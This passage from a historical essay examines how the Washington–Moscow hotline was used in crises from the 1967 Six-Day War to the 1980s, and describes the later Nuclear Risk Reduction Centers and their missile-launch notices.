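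Kosygin wrote that the great powers had a duty to end the fighting immediately. He said the Soviet government would work for this, and he hoped the Americans would do the same and use their influence with Israel. Johnson agreed, promised to use all his influence, and asked for Soviet support in the UN Security Council.

Little of this was new. At 5:25 that morning Secretary of State Dean Rusk had sent the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, a telegram urging both governments to work through the Security Council. When an American diplomat delivered it in Moscow, Gromyko replied in much the same terms as Kosygin. The diplomat's report reached Washington at 9:34, more than four hours after Rusk sent the telegram. The hotline was much faster, with Kosygin and Johnson completing their exchange in 72 minutes, but no decision that morning depended on the time saved.

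The privacy of the line probably mattered more. Over the hotline, Kosygin could speak of a shared duty without his Arab allies listening. That evening the Soviet government publicly demanded, in much harsher language, that the United Nations condemn Israel. Johnson knew within hours of the war's outbreak that the Soviet premier wanted at least to appear to be working for a ceasefire.

Simon and Simon suspect that it was only an appearance. They argue that the Politburo, the top Soviet decision-making body, had the message drafted before the war and used it to buy time for the Arab armies. Kosygin had inspected the hotline equipment beforehand and asked how it worked. His message also mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Jordan and Syria had been fighting for hours. This evidence is suggestive but not strong. A government that expected a war would have good reason to check its emergency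 line, and Simon and Simon concede that Moscow may not yet have known about the other fronts. Such a vague message also seems unlikely to have gained much time when Washington was already pressing for a ceasefire at the UN.

### Early troubles with the link

Kosygin's first message began by asking whether Johnson was standing by the machine. He was not, because the American terminal was in the Pentagon. McNamara told him that the White House Situation Room also had a "hook-up," and Johnson said he could be there in ten minutes. *Hot Line*, a page on The Liberty Incident, a website about the attack on the ship, says instead that McNamara discovered that the terminal was in the Pentagon and had the line extended to the White House. Both accounts may be partly right if the existing hook-up was only a relay. Either way, the Americans were still working out where Johnson should use the line after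 Kosygin had started writing to him.

The Soviets cared more about Johnson's presence than the Americans had expected. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, was in Washington that week and joined the Situation Room meetings. He recalled in a 1968 interview, recorded in the Office of the Historian's *245. Memorandum of Conversation*, that the Soviets asked more than once when Johnson would arrive and wanted him physically present before the exchange began.

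Nobody had settled how the two leaders should address each other, so the American operators asked their counterparts in Moscow for the proper form. The Soviet operators answered "Comrade Kosygin," and the Americans used it. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington, happened to be at the Moscow end. He later told Thompson that the message had startled him and that the Soviets had wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them. Dobrynin knew Americans well and guessed what had happened, but another official might have taken offense.

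The most damaging problem arose outside the hotline. On June 6 Kosygin asked for a ceasefire and an Israeli withdrawal, and Johnson suggested that the Soviets support an American draft resolution calling for both. Kosygin took more than eight hours to reply, and by then the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, Nikolai Fedorenko, had accepted a resolution that called only for a ceasefire. Johnson's advisers were surprised and delighted. According to Thompson, they would probably have accepted the version with withdrawal, and Kosygin now wanted to back away from what his ambassador had agreed to.

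Simon and Simon give a somewhat different account, in which Moscow had approved the text and authorized Fedorenko to settle for a simple ceasefire if he could get nothing better. But those instructions came late and in a hurry, after a deputy foreign minister had telephoned New York on an unsecured line to say they were on the way. Kosygin demanded withdrawal again on June 8, which suggests he was unhappy with the result. If Thompson was right about what Washington would have accepted, the Soviet Union lost an important concession because Moscow's instructions reached its negotiator more slowly than hotline messages reached Washington.

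### Explaining the aircraft, June 8

Egypt had accused American carrier aircraft of fighting on Israel's side, and the Soviet press repeated the charge. On June 6 Johnson told Kosygin he was "puzzled" by the charge and pointed out that Kosygin knew where the American carriers were (*175. Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*). Moscow checked with its own ships in the Mediterranean, whose crews had seen no American planes attack Egypt, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet media. Kosygin did not tell Johnson about the inquiry, and four days later Johnson was still asking him to deny the story in public.

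Then, on June 8, Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship off the Sinai coast. The commander of the US Sixth Fleet in the Mediterranean did not know who the attackers were. He ordered two carriers to launch eight attack planes, with fighter escorts, to defend the ship, which was at the edge of Egyptian waters. The flight would have looked like proof of the Egyptian charge to anyone watching on radar.

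Documents in the Jewish Virtual Library record the next two hours. At 10:15 a.m. a State Department official telephoned the senior Soviet diplomat in Washington and told him that the planes were going only to investigate. At 10:40 the fleet commander recalled the planes. Five minutes later the Pentagon received word from Tel Aviv that Israel had admitted attacking the ship by mistake. Johnson approved a hotline message at 11:00, and it reached Moscow at 11:24. In it he told Kosygin that investigation was the "sole purpose" of the flight and asked him to inform the "proper parties." At 12:20 Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to President Nasser of Egypt.

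Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, wrote to the president within half an hour that this was one of the reasons for having the link. Thompson called it a very successful use of the link that made a big impression on the Russians. Rusk told senators the next day that the government had used the line "for the purpose for which it was invented," according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*.

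The message left Washington 37 minutes after the fleet commander had recalled the planes. By the fleet's own estimate, the first of them would otherwise have reached the Liberty at about 11:15, and the explanation would have come too late to prepare anyone for their arrival. The explanation was also not quite true, because the pilots had orders to protect the ship and permission to destroy its attackers, so investigation was not their only purpose. The most important assurance, that the planes were not on their way to bomb Egypt, was accurate.

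The Soviet embassy had the news more than an hour before Kosygin received the hotline message, so the hotline was not the fastest way to inform the Soviet government. But it delivered the explanation to Kosygin himself, in the president's name, and brought a written answer within the hour. It also gave Washington a way to reach Cairo through Moscow when, by Johnson's count, seven Arab governments had broken off relations with the United States. Egypt had little reason to believe a public American denial and may have listened more readily to its Soviet ally. The message may have prevented a misunderstanding, but the American documents do not show that Soviet or Egyptian forces were about to react to the planes, so it cannot be credited with preventing a clash.

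### The warning of June 10

By June 9 the fighting with Egypt and Jordan was almost over, and Israel had attacked Syria, the Arab ally Moscow valued most. At 8:48 the next morning Kosygin sent Johnson a message warning that unless military action stopped "in the next few hours," the Soviet Union would have to make an "independent decision," which might lead to a clash and "a grave catastrophe." He said Moscow would warn Israel that it was ready to take necessary actions, "including military," and asked for Johnson's views.

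Johnson's advisers gathered in the Situation Room. Thompson checked the Russian text to make sure it contained the word "military". In *244. Memorandum for the Record*, Saunders recorded CIA director Richard Helms's recollection that for the first couple of hours people spoke in the lowest voices he had ever heard at such a meeting. The advisers debated whether the Soviets meant to send forces or were testing the Americans. Some worried that too polite an answer would look like backing down under a threat.

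Johnson chose to answer calmly. He described how the United States had pressed Israel overnight, passed on an Israeli report that the firing had stopped, and asked Moscow to appeal to Syria, which Washington could not reach. Five minutes later, Kosygin replied that the report was wrong, that the Soviets were in constant contact with Damascus, and that Israel was advancing on the city. He did not repeat the threat, but asked Johnson to do everything possible to stop the fighting.

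Even here, the sources differ on the wording. The published translation quotes Kosygin as writing that "the matter cannot be postponed," while the notes of Thompson's interview quote him as saying that "action" could not be postponed. A nervous reader could have taken the second version as another threat, since it came an hour after a threat of military action.

#### The Sixth Fleet

While Johnson was briefly out of the room, McNamara asked whether to turn the Sixth Fleet toward the eastern Mediterranean. Thompson and Helms agreed, and Helms pointed out that the Soviet submarines following the fleet would report the change of course to Moscow at once. When Johnson came back, he approved the move, and McNamara telephoned the order.

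The written order, timed at 11:22 a.m., was cautious. Two carrier groups were to steam at moderate speed toward a point about a hundred nautical miles off the coast of Israel and Lebanon and go no farther without permission. Commanders were not to tell the press why. Johnson had used the hotline two days earlier to explain the flight of eight aircraft, but he did not mention the ships in any of his three messages that morning. He wanted the Soviets to notice the fleet and draw their own conclusions.

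Simon and Simon reject some historians' claim that the fleet made Moscow back down. They argue that the orders went out too late, and the times support them. Kosygin had dropped the threat by 9:44, and his last, more cooperative message left Moscow nine minutes after the written order went out. McNamara's telephone call came earlier, at a time nobody recorded, but before the fleet could influence Kosygin, the ships had to turn, the submarines had to notice, and their report had to reach him.

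#### What the line added to the threat

Moscow could make threats without the hotline. On June 9 the Soviet Union and its allies publicly promised to help the Arabs resist Israel, and on June 10 a Soviet diplomat at the UN warned an American colleague that Moscow would have to respond if Israel took Damascus. Kosygin's hotline message was more explicit than the public statement and set a time limit. Because the message was private, he or Johnson could back down without doing so publicly.

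The two sides exchanged six messages in a little over three hours. Each had information the other lacked, because Washington was in touch with Israel and Moscow with Syria, so they could check the two allies' accounts against each other. An ambassador could have delivered Kosygin's warning but could not have carried that many replies back and forth in a morning.

This exchange affected what at least one American official told Israel. Under Secretary of State Nicholas Katzenbach, who had left the Situation Room to put pressure on Israel, met the Israeli ambassador at 10 a.m. He told him that Washington had passed Israel's claim of a ceasefire to the Russians and asked whether it was true. "It had better be," he added, according to the American record, "or our credibility with the Russians would suffer." By repeating Israel's assurance over the hotline, Johnson had given his own government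 a stronger reason to make sure Israel kept its word.

Simon and Simon nevertheless call Kosygin's use of the line reckless, and say the crisis ended well mainly because the Americans stayed calm. They also see a danger in how fast the exchange moved. Moscow had told a KGB officer in Washington to sound out an American official over lunch that day about how the United States would react to Soviet intervention, but the exchange was over by lunchtime. If it had gone badly, the Soviet leaders would have had to decide what to do without hearing from him.

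### What ended the fighting

Two weeks later, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, Johnson praised Kosygin for opening communication over the hotline and said that together they had managed to "alleviate the situation." Other participants remembered June 10 as a moment of extreme danger. In 1968 *Reader's Digest* published a dramatic account of a "war of nerves," based on interviews with people involved. According to JTA's *‘reader's Digest’ Reports Kosygin Hot Line Pressure on Lbj During Six-day War* (1968), the magazine reported that the leaders used the line five times. That number is correct only as a count of the days on which they used it.

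The telegrams from Tel Aviv suggest a less dramatic ending. At 2:50 a.m. on June 10, six hours before Kosygin's warning, Washington received word that Israel hoped to achieve a ceasefire within hours and did not intend to march on Damascus. Israel said it wanted to silence the Syrian guns overlooking its settlements, and by that morning its troops were taking the high ground. Officials in the Situation Room learned from televised UN proceedings that Israel would accept whatever ceasefire arrangements the UN's representative suggested, and Bundy wrote this into Johnson's next message. Helms remembered people relaxing as it became clear that the fighting was "petering out."

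Soviet pressure may still have shortened the war. The American ambassador in Tel Aviv had been stressing the Soviet danger to the Israelis since early morning, before Kosygin wrote to Johnson. That evening he reported that they understood it, and that before Washington's latest demand reached them they had already decided they needed an effective ceasefire "whatever the military position on the ground". But the Israelis had several reasons besides the hotline message to fear Soviet intervention. Moscow, for example, had broken off diplomatic relations with Israel two hours before Kosygin sent the message. The hotline probably helped stop the two superpowers from misjudging each other while Israel finished its offensive, rather than helping to end the offensive.

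Regular contact during the war did not make the two governments confide in each other afterwards. When Kosygin decided to come to the UN later in June, Rusk complained to senators that Kosygin had given Washington no private notice, despite several days of messages over the hotline. At Glassboro, Kosygin turned down Johnson's suggestion of yearly summits, saying that Johnson could use the hotline whenever he wanted to talk. Simon and Simon take this as a sign that Moscow saw the line as one diplomatic tool among many. Neither government used it in a crisis again for another four years.

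## Upgrades, later use and crises without use, 1971 to 1991

Washington and Moscow had already agreed to rebuild the hotline when they next used it in a crisis, in December 1971. Digging had cut the original cable more than once, and its only backup was a radio circuit. American and Soviet delegations were then negotiating limits on nuclear weapons in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), and they set up one working group on nuclear accidents and another on the hotline. According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, each group produced an agreement, and the two governments signed the hotline agreement on September 30, 1971.

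### From cable to e-mail

The new main link had two satellite circuits. The United States provided one through Intelsat, a commercial system whose satellites stay above the same point on the equator. The Soviet Union provided the other through four of its Molniya II satellites, which follow long, narrow orbits. Each Molniya spends hours high over the northern hemisphere and then swings low around the far side of the earth, so operators had to switch satellites every four hours. If one system failed, the other could carry the messages. Because of the harsh Soviet winters, engineers built a second Intelsat ground station near Lvov, now in western Ukraine.

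The satellites went into service on January 16, 1978, more than six years after the agreement. The cable became the backup, and the radio circuit closed. The new route was much harder to cut by accident, but it still carried only typed text and was no faster than before.

In May 1983 President Reagan proposed adding fax machines, and the two governments agreed on July 17, 1984. A fax could carry maps, charts, photographs and handwriting, so a government could show where a ship or an aircraft had gone by marking a map, leaving less text for the other side to translate. Fax was also faster. Crypto Museum gives a speed of 6 to 15 seconds a page, but according to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* the chosen machine took 40 seconds a page. Even at that speed, Khrushchev's letter of October 26, 1962, which ran to about ten pages, would have gone through in under seven minutes instead of about 45.

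The fax link entered service in 1986, and the teleprinters shut down two years later. Encryption still used random keys, stored on floppy disks instead of paper tape. A 1985 presidential directive required two people to take part in releasing any American message, and the president to approve it explicitly, so that nobody could send one by mistake.

On January 1, 2008, a dedicated computer network took over. Operators coordinate by chat, and the governments' messages go by e-mail, which arrives almost instantly and can carry scanned images and files. A fiber-optic cable replaced the old backup cable. Presidents' telephone calls go over a separate Direct Voice Link, in use since about 1990, and staff usually schedule them in advance so that interpreters can be present.

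These upgrades made the line more reliable and sped up transmission, but transmission had been only a small part of the delay even in 1967. The upgrades did not help leaders decide more quickly what to write.

### The agreement on nuclear accidents

The other agreement from the talks was the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War. Miller notes that it specified some of the circumstances in which the two sides would use the hotline, something they had not done in 1963.

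Each government promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. If one of its own weapons was involved, it also had to try to make the weapon harmless or destroy it. Each government also had to notify the other immediately if its missile warning system detected unidentified objects, or if something seemed to be interfering with that system or its communications, when either could create a risk of war. It had to give advance notice of planned missile launches if the missile would fly beyond its national territory in the other side's direction. The governments were to use the hotline as the main channel for urgent messages of this kind.

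Apart from the rule on launches, these duties depend on the reporting government's judgment. Officials who believe they have an incident under control can decide that it creates no risk of war and that they need not report it to the other side.

### India and Pakistan, December 1971

The Nixon administration first used the hotline on December 12, 1971. India, which had Soviet support, was defeating Pakistan in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. The administration wanted the Soviet government to stop India from attacking West Pakistan next.

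Nixon wrote in *Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev* that he had waited 72 hours for a Soviet reply before starting moves in the UN Security Council, and could not now reverse them. He complained that Indian assurances "still lack any concreteness" and warned that time was short to avoid "consequences neither of us want." He also proposed continuing to consult "through established confidential channels," so even in his hotline message he expected the main discussion to happen elsewhere.

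The Soviet answer over the hotline, received at 5 a.m. the next day, promised only that Moscow was clarifying the circumstances in India. Alexander Haig, deputy to national security adviser Henry Kissinger, commented, "Obviously we are still in a holding pattern," according to a note to the Office of the Historian's *Message From the Soviet Leadership to President Nixon*. A Soviet diplomat, Yuli Vorontsov, delivered the substantive reply at 3 a.m. on December 14, according to an American *Memorandum for the Record*. It relayed firm assurances from India's leaders that they had no plans to seize West Pakistani territory. Washington found this vague, and Haig and Kissinger questioned Vorontsov in person. He told Haig that, as he personally understood it, the assurance also covered the Pakistani-held part of Kashmir. The Office of the Historian's *Message From the Government of the United States*,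 a summary that Washington gave China that week, describes these exchanges.

The documents show who sent the hotline messages and what they contained, but the messages' effect is doubtful. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that he and Haig drafted the American message "to keep up the pressure." The fighting ended within days, but by then Washington had pressed Moscow through several channels, and nothing indicates that the hotline mattered more than the others.

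Using the hotline in 1971 added emphasis, and the choice had little to do with speed. *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* (Simon and Simon, 2020) cites Kissinger's memoirs for the claim that ordinary diplomatic communications were at least as fast by the late 1960s.

### October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973. By Simon and Simon's count, Nixon and Brezhnev exchanged 30 messages that month, only eight of them over the hotline. Most of the others passed between Kissinger, now also secretary of state, and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The two leaders were used to this route, having exchanged 55 messages before the war and met at two summits. Just before the fighting began, Kissinger suggested that Dobrynin contact Moscow over the hotline, to show he had nothing to hide. Dobrynin telephoned through the White House switchboard instead.

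The superpowers arranged a ceasefire for October 22, but Israeli forces kept moving and surrounded Egypt's Third Army near the Suez Canal. The table shows the route of the main messages between Washington and Moscow over the next five days.

| Washington time | Sender | Route | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 23, 10:40 a.m. | Brezhnev | Soviet diplomat, by telephone | Israel has broken the ceasefire |
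| October 23, 12:36 p.m. | Brezhnev | Hotline | Demands joint action |
| October 23, 1:10 p.m. | Nixon | Hotline | Blames Egypt, promises to press Israel |
| October 24, morning | Brezhnev | Dobrynin, by telephone | Israel is attacking again |
| October 24, 1 p.m. | Nixon | Soviet embassy | Steps taken with Israel |
| October 24, about 10 p.m. | Brezhnev | Dobrynin, by telephone | Proposes a joint force, threatens to act alone |
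| October 25, 5:40 a.m. | Nixon | Soviet embassy | Reply to the threat |
| October 25 | Brezhnev | Dobrynin | Agrees to send observers |
| October 26, after 9 p.m. | Brezhnev | Hotline | American alert, supplies for the Third Army |
| October 27, 1 a.m. | Nixon | Hotline | Will raise the supplies with Israel |
| October 27, 8:55 a.m. | Nixon | Hotline | Israel has let a convoy through |

The two sides sent three more hotline messages on October 23.

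#### An accusation over the hotline

In the first hotline message of the war, *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, Brezhnev wrote that the reason for Israel's "treachery" was "more obvious to you." He suspected that Kissinger had made a secret deal in Tel Aviv, which was close to the truth. *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr, 2003), a collection of declassified documents, includes the record of an October 22 meeting in which Kissinger told the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, that Washington would make no violent protest if her forces moved while he was flying home.

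Nixon replied over the hotline 34 minutes after Brezhnev's letter arrived, writing that he understood the Egyptians to have broken the ceasefire. Kissinger probably drafted the reply, though Burr writes that Kissinger understood Israel to be the side on the offensive. The reply was misleading, and Brezhnev already suspected deceit when he received it.

#### The letter of October 24

The most dangerous message of the war came by telephone, not over the hotline. Just before 10 p.m. on October 24, Dobrynin called Kissinger and dictated a letter from Brezhnev. *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* proposed that the two countries send troops to Egypt together. If Washington would not, Brezhnev wrote, Moscow would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally."

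American officials responded by raising their forces' readiness to DEFCON 3, the middle of a five-step scale. Their written reply did not reach the Soviet embassy until 5:40 the next morning, according to a note in the Office of the Historian's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973*.

Brezhnev did not explain in the letter why he sent it through his ambassador, but speed is a likely reason. The Office of the Historian's *Transcript of Telephone Conversation* shows that Dobrynin had read Kissinger another of Brezhnev's messages that morning, already in English, and that Kissinger had immediately replied with four steps Washington had taken. Brezhnev's hotline message of October 26 began to arrive shortly after 9 p.m. but did not reach the White House Situation Room until 11:35.

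The ambassador also gave Moscow a route to Kissinger, who was running American policy while the Watergate scandal consumed Nixon's presidency. Burr writes that Nixon did not see Brezhnev's letter until the next day, though in his memoirs Nixon describes telling his aides that night to plan a firm response. A hotline message addressed to the president would probably have ended up with Kissinger too.

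Simon and Simon attribute the choice to trust. They argue that the hotline is a symbol that prompts rival leaders to act for a while as if they trusted each other, and that Nixon and Brezhnev, who had built up some personal trust through their letters, turned to it only when that trust gave way. This is consistent with Brezhnev's behavior on October 26, when, bewildered by the alert, he went back to the hotline and made no further threats. But it fits his earlier messages less well. On October 23 he used the hotline to hint that Washington was behind Israel's treachery, and on October 24, with his doubts about Nixon growing, he sent a much graver letter by the usual route. Speed and habit seem to explain the choice more simply.

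Dictation seems to have introduced errors. The English text contains the odd sentence "It is necessary to adhere without delay," in which "adhere" may be a mishearing of "act here." Nixon quoted the threat back on October 27 in *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, but Brezhnev's "act jointly with us" had become "act promptly with us." Neither error changed the meaning much, but the hotline's rule that each side writes in its own language is meant to prevent such errors.

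A faster channel would not have made the Americans reply sooner that night. Kissinger later wrote that he wanted to shock the Soviets out of acting alone, and Nixon wrote that words were not making the point. They were trying to frighten the Soviets, and a prompt explanation would have worked against that. They may also have misread the letter. Kissinger and Haig, the White House chief of staff, agreed on the telephone that the Soviets were exploiting Nixon's weakness. Radchenko (2018) argues in *Stumbling Toward Armageddon*, using newer evidence, that the Soviets were managing the crisis badly rather than trying to undermine American influence.

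In the last hotline messages, Brezhnev asked for food and medical supplies to reach the trapped Egyptian Third Army. Nixon promised to take this up with Israel, and about eight hours later he reported that a convoy had permission to pass. Washington had its own reasons to save the army, so the request may have changed little, but it gave the two leaders a practical problem they could settle.

### Cyprus, 1974

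There is much less evidence for the next reported use, during Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974. Maranzani, writing for History.com, says Nixon and Brezhnev used the line to ease tension, and Crypto Museum lists Cyprus among the line's uses. Neither describes a message, and the sender, content and effect are unknown.

A report from the previous year shows why this calls for caution. According to an agency story reprinted in Dawn's *Hot line activated* (2023), Nixon and Brezhnev canceled public appearances within 15 minutes of each other on October 25, 1973, and reporters guessed that they had been in contact over the hotline. The two leaders had been exchanging messages, but Simon and Simon's count includes no hotline traffic that day.

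### Carter's messages and Afghanistan, 1977 to 1980

President Jimmy Carter used the hotline more freely. Simon and Simon (2024), in *Emotion norm violations in small communities*, found ten messages between him and Brezhnev, and perhaps two more whose texts are missing. Carter started every exchange.

| Carter's first message | Subject | Carter's purpose | Brezhnev's response |
|---|---|---|---|
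| March 4, 1977 | SALT II arms talks | Improve the tone of the talks | Replied through ordinary channels |
| October 5, 1978 | Civil war in Lebanon | Get help in influencing Syria | Offered to cooperate, asked him to restrain Israel |
| February 17, 1979 | China's attack on Vietnam | Urge restraint | Told him to appeal to China |
| September 25, 1979 | Soviet brigade in Cuba | Have the troops removed | Refused |
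| December 29, 1979 | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | Demand withdrawal | Said the Afghan government had asked for help |
| December 3, 1980 | Unrest in Poland | Deter a Soviet invasion | No reply over the hotline |

None of these was a direct superpower crisis that could easily have led to nuclear war. Carter's 1977 message about arms control shocked the Soviets, who took the line very seriously and privately asked him not to use it that way again. They had reason to object, because messages that are not urgent may cause needless alarm at first, and recipients eventually stop assuming that a hotline message is urgent.

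Carter's use of the hotline in February 1979 came closest to its original purpose. China had attacked Vietnam, a Soviet ally, shortly after its leader, Deng Xiaoping, visited Washington, and Carter wanted to assure Brezhnev that he and Deng had not planned the attack together. The hotline worked, but Carter's message never explicitly gave that assurance, and Brezhnev replied by asking whether the timing was "a simple coincidence."

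In December 1979 Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, killed its president, Hafizullah Amin, and installed a successor. Carter wrote to Brezhnev on December 29, calling the invasion "a clear threat to peace" and warning that it would damage relations throughout the world unless the Soviets pulled back.

Brezhnev replied the same day, saying that the Afghan government had asked for the troops. Carter noted in the margin that the leaders who had supposedly asked for them "were assassinated." He then said on television that Brezhnev's answer was false.

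The exchange worked technically. The message arrived, and Moscow understood it and sent a clearly attributed answer within a day. Carter could tell that Brezhnev's answer was false only because he had other evidence of what had happened in Kabul. The exchange did not get Soviet troops to withdraw, and it probably was not meant mainly to persuade. Carter wanted to punish Moscow for the invasion, and by discussing a private reply in public he gave Soviet leaders less reason to be candid on the line in future.

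### Lebanon in 1982 and the last Soviet years

Crypto Museum also lists a use of the hotline over Israel's 1982 invasion of Lebanon, but again gives no sender, content or effect. The documented exchange about Lebanon took place in October 1978. Crypto Museum also dates the use over Poland to 1981, although the known messages are from December 1980. These entries may refer to separate messages that remain secret, or somebody may have confused the dates. The Arms Control Association says that the Reagan administration used the line several times, but gives no dates.

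In 1986 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, reportedly sent Reagan a 13-page handwritten letter over the new fax link. Reagan is said to have used the hotline that year to threaten Moscow over the arrest of Nicholas Daniloff, an American journalist. President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev reportedly used it during the Gulf War of 1991.

### Alarms without a message

The hotline played no known part in several of the most dangerous moments of its first three decades. On November 9, 1979, data from a test scenario entered the live warning system, and computers at NORAD showed what looked like a full-scale Soviet nuclear attack. In 1980 a faulty computer chip caused more false warnings. Each time, American officers checked their satellites and radars, found no missiles and stood down.

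In September 1983 the Soviet warning system indicated incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged this a false alarm and told his superiors so. That November, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its staffs practiced the release of nuclear weapons. Some Soviet officials feared it might be cover for a real attack, though historians disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders took the idea.

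*The Washington-Moscow Hotline* reports that the line apparently went unused in the 1979 alarm and during Able Archer. The published lists of its uses do not mention the alarms of 1980 or September 1983. This is good evidence that nobody sent a message, but it is not conclusive because both governments keep their records largely closed.

These look like the misunderstandings for which the two governments had built the hotline, but the alarmed side had several reasons not to use it to ask a question. One was that a missile needed about half an hour to fly between the two countries, and the quickest exchanges of June 1967 took nearly that long from question to answer. Officers could check their own sensors in minutes.

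Moscow could also have denied an attack whether or not it had launched one, and after the exchange over Afghanistan no American president could assume that a Soviet reply would be true. Asking would have been dangerous too, because it would have shown the other side that a warning system had failed or, if the attack was real, that the target had detected it and might be about to respond.

The 1971 agreement's rule on unidentified objects arguably required the United States to notify the Soviet Union of the American false alarms in 1979 and 1980. But American officers soon knew that there were no objects, so officials could reasonably conclude that the rule did not apply. The Soviet Union could have made the same argument about its own false alarm in September 1983. A hotline message may be unnecessary when officers catch a false alarm quickly, and not sending one did no known harm in these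 cases.

Able Archer was different. The Soviets who were worried did not ask about the exercise, and NATO could not reassure them because it did not know they were worried. The officers running the exercise saw nothing unusual happening, so they had no reason to think a message was necessary.

The hotline was also poorly suited to preventing the shooting down of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 on September 1, 1983. A Soviet fighter destroyed the airliner after it strayed into Soviet airspace, killing everyone aboard. Soviet air defense officers had to identify the aircraft while it was still within reach. A link between heads of government could not easily help them, because Washington would first have had to learn that the plane was in danger. A line between air defense or air traffic control centers would have had a better chance of helping. Afterwards, the hotline could carry explanations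 or protests, but both governments had other ways to send those.

American and Soviet negotiators had met in Moscow only weeks earlier, in August 1983, to discuss adding fax to the hotline. Their next round came in January 1984, after the airliner, the Soviet false alarm and Able Archer. Faster equipment could not have made a frightened government use the hotline to ask a question. A more promising approach was for the side planning a launch or an exercise to announce it before the other side had cause for alarm. The 1971 agreement had already required this for some missile launches, and from 1987 the two governments built permanent offices to handle such notices.

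## US–Russian notification centers and military lines, 1987 to 2026

Washington and Moscow agreed to create the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1987. Unlike the hotline, which leaders use when something has already gone wrong, the centers exchange factual information every day, mostly before anyone has cause for alarm. The officials who send it do not need to ask a president first.

### What Nunn and Warner proposed

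In 1983, a working group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner urged the two governments to open centers that would keep a 24-hour watch for events that might lead to a nuclear incident. As Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the plan, the two staffs would explain actions that the other side might misread, stay in close contact during an incident of nuclear terrorism, and discuss nuclear doctrines and forces. These exchanges would be voluntary.

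The crises of autumn 1983 increased support for the plan, and in 1984 Nunn and Warner sponsored a Senate resolution urging President Reagan to negotiate. Reagan and Gorbachev took up the idea at their Geneva summit in November 1985. After two informal meetings of experts, the formal negotiations took only three days, in January and May 1987, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. Secretary of State George Shultz and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed the agreement in Washington on September 15, and the centers opened on April 1, 1988.

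The negotiators kept the exchange of notices and dropped most of the rest of the plan. The centers have no role in managing a crisis, and the agreement does not mention terrorism or discussions of doctrine. CIA reports from the time suggest that the American delegation proposed various roles for the centers, including giving notice of military exercises, but the Soviet delegation insisted on limiting them to nuclear matters. This contradicts the suspicion of some American commentators that the Reagan administration had narrowed the plan to limit Congress's influence over its negotiations.

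The cuts may have mattered less than they seem to. Two members of the working group, Barry Blechman and Michael Krepon, had written in 1986 that most of the centers' work would be technical and would take place before any crisis. According to a 1987 National Academy of Sciences report, such centers might be better at avoiding crises than at managing them. Officials need instructions from their government on every point when they discuss nuclear doctrine, but not when they pass on the date of a missile test. A center that helped manage crises would also have given the two governments a second channel alongside the hotline, and the messages sent over the two might have differed.

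*Letter Dated 8 March 1988 Addressed to the President of the Conference* (Friedersdorf, 1988) gives the full text of the agreement, which lists only two kinds of notice. Both concern ballistic missile launches, and agreements from 1971 and 1972 already required them, so at first the centers only provided a better route for existing notices. The two governments could add to the list by further agreement, and either could send other messages "as a display of good will." All messages were to stay confidential unless both sides agreed otherwise.

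### How a center works

The American center is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defense. Foreign service officers, civil servants and technicians staff the American center around the clock, according to the U.S. Department of State's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). It exchanges messages with more than 55 governments, and its watch officers work in six languages.

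The original link between the centers ran separately from the hotline but copied much of its equipment, including the satellite circuits, fax machines and encryption keys on floppy disks. As on the hotline, each side wrote in its own language. Operators coordinated each transmission over a second, typed connection, so the sender could check that a message had arrived. A printer recorded what they typed. In the mid-1990s scanned files replaced the faxes. The American center's director, Jody Daniel, told Gottemoeller and Zhukov in 2023 that staff tested the line every two hours.

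#### One missile test, from notice to launch

Under a 1988 agreement, Russia must notify the United States at least 24 hours before it tests a long-range missile. According to Pacific Forum, the notice gives the precise launch area for a missile fired from land but only the general area for one fired at sea. It also gives the coordinates where the missile will come down, or several sets of coordinates if it carries more than one warhead. The notice covers a four-day period, so a short delay does not require another one.

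In Washington, a communications officer receives the notice and hands it to a watch officer, who translates it and writes a cable. After the center's front office reviews the cable, the watch officer sends it to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and to interested offices in the State Department. An officer at the center described these steps in a U.S. Department of State video (2012). When American sensors later detect a launch from the announced area, the military already has an explanation for it.

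These steps take time, but with a day's notice that does little harm. Nor does anyone have to decide whether sending a message is wise. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the notices as in essence "preauthorized," because the two governments settled in advance what to report and in what form. On the leaders' hotline, somebody has to make that decision during the emergency, and in the alarms of 1979 to 1983 apparently nobody chose to send a message. (People who want a channel for AI incidents often cite the centers as a model, as Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, notes.)

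A launch notice is also easier to believe than a leader's assurance, because the recipient can soon check whether the missile leaves the announced area and heads for the announced target. The notices help prevent a government from mistaking a real test for an attack, but they offer little protection against deliberate deception. A government planning an attack could announce a test as cover, and the other side would discover the lie only when the missile took the wrong course.

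A separate agreement, in force since January 1990, requires each side to give at least 14 days' notice of one major exercise a year that involves heavy bombers (summarized in the Nonpro Archive's *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises*, 1990). This would have done little about Able Archer in 1983, because that was a NATO staff exercise.

#### How many messages

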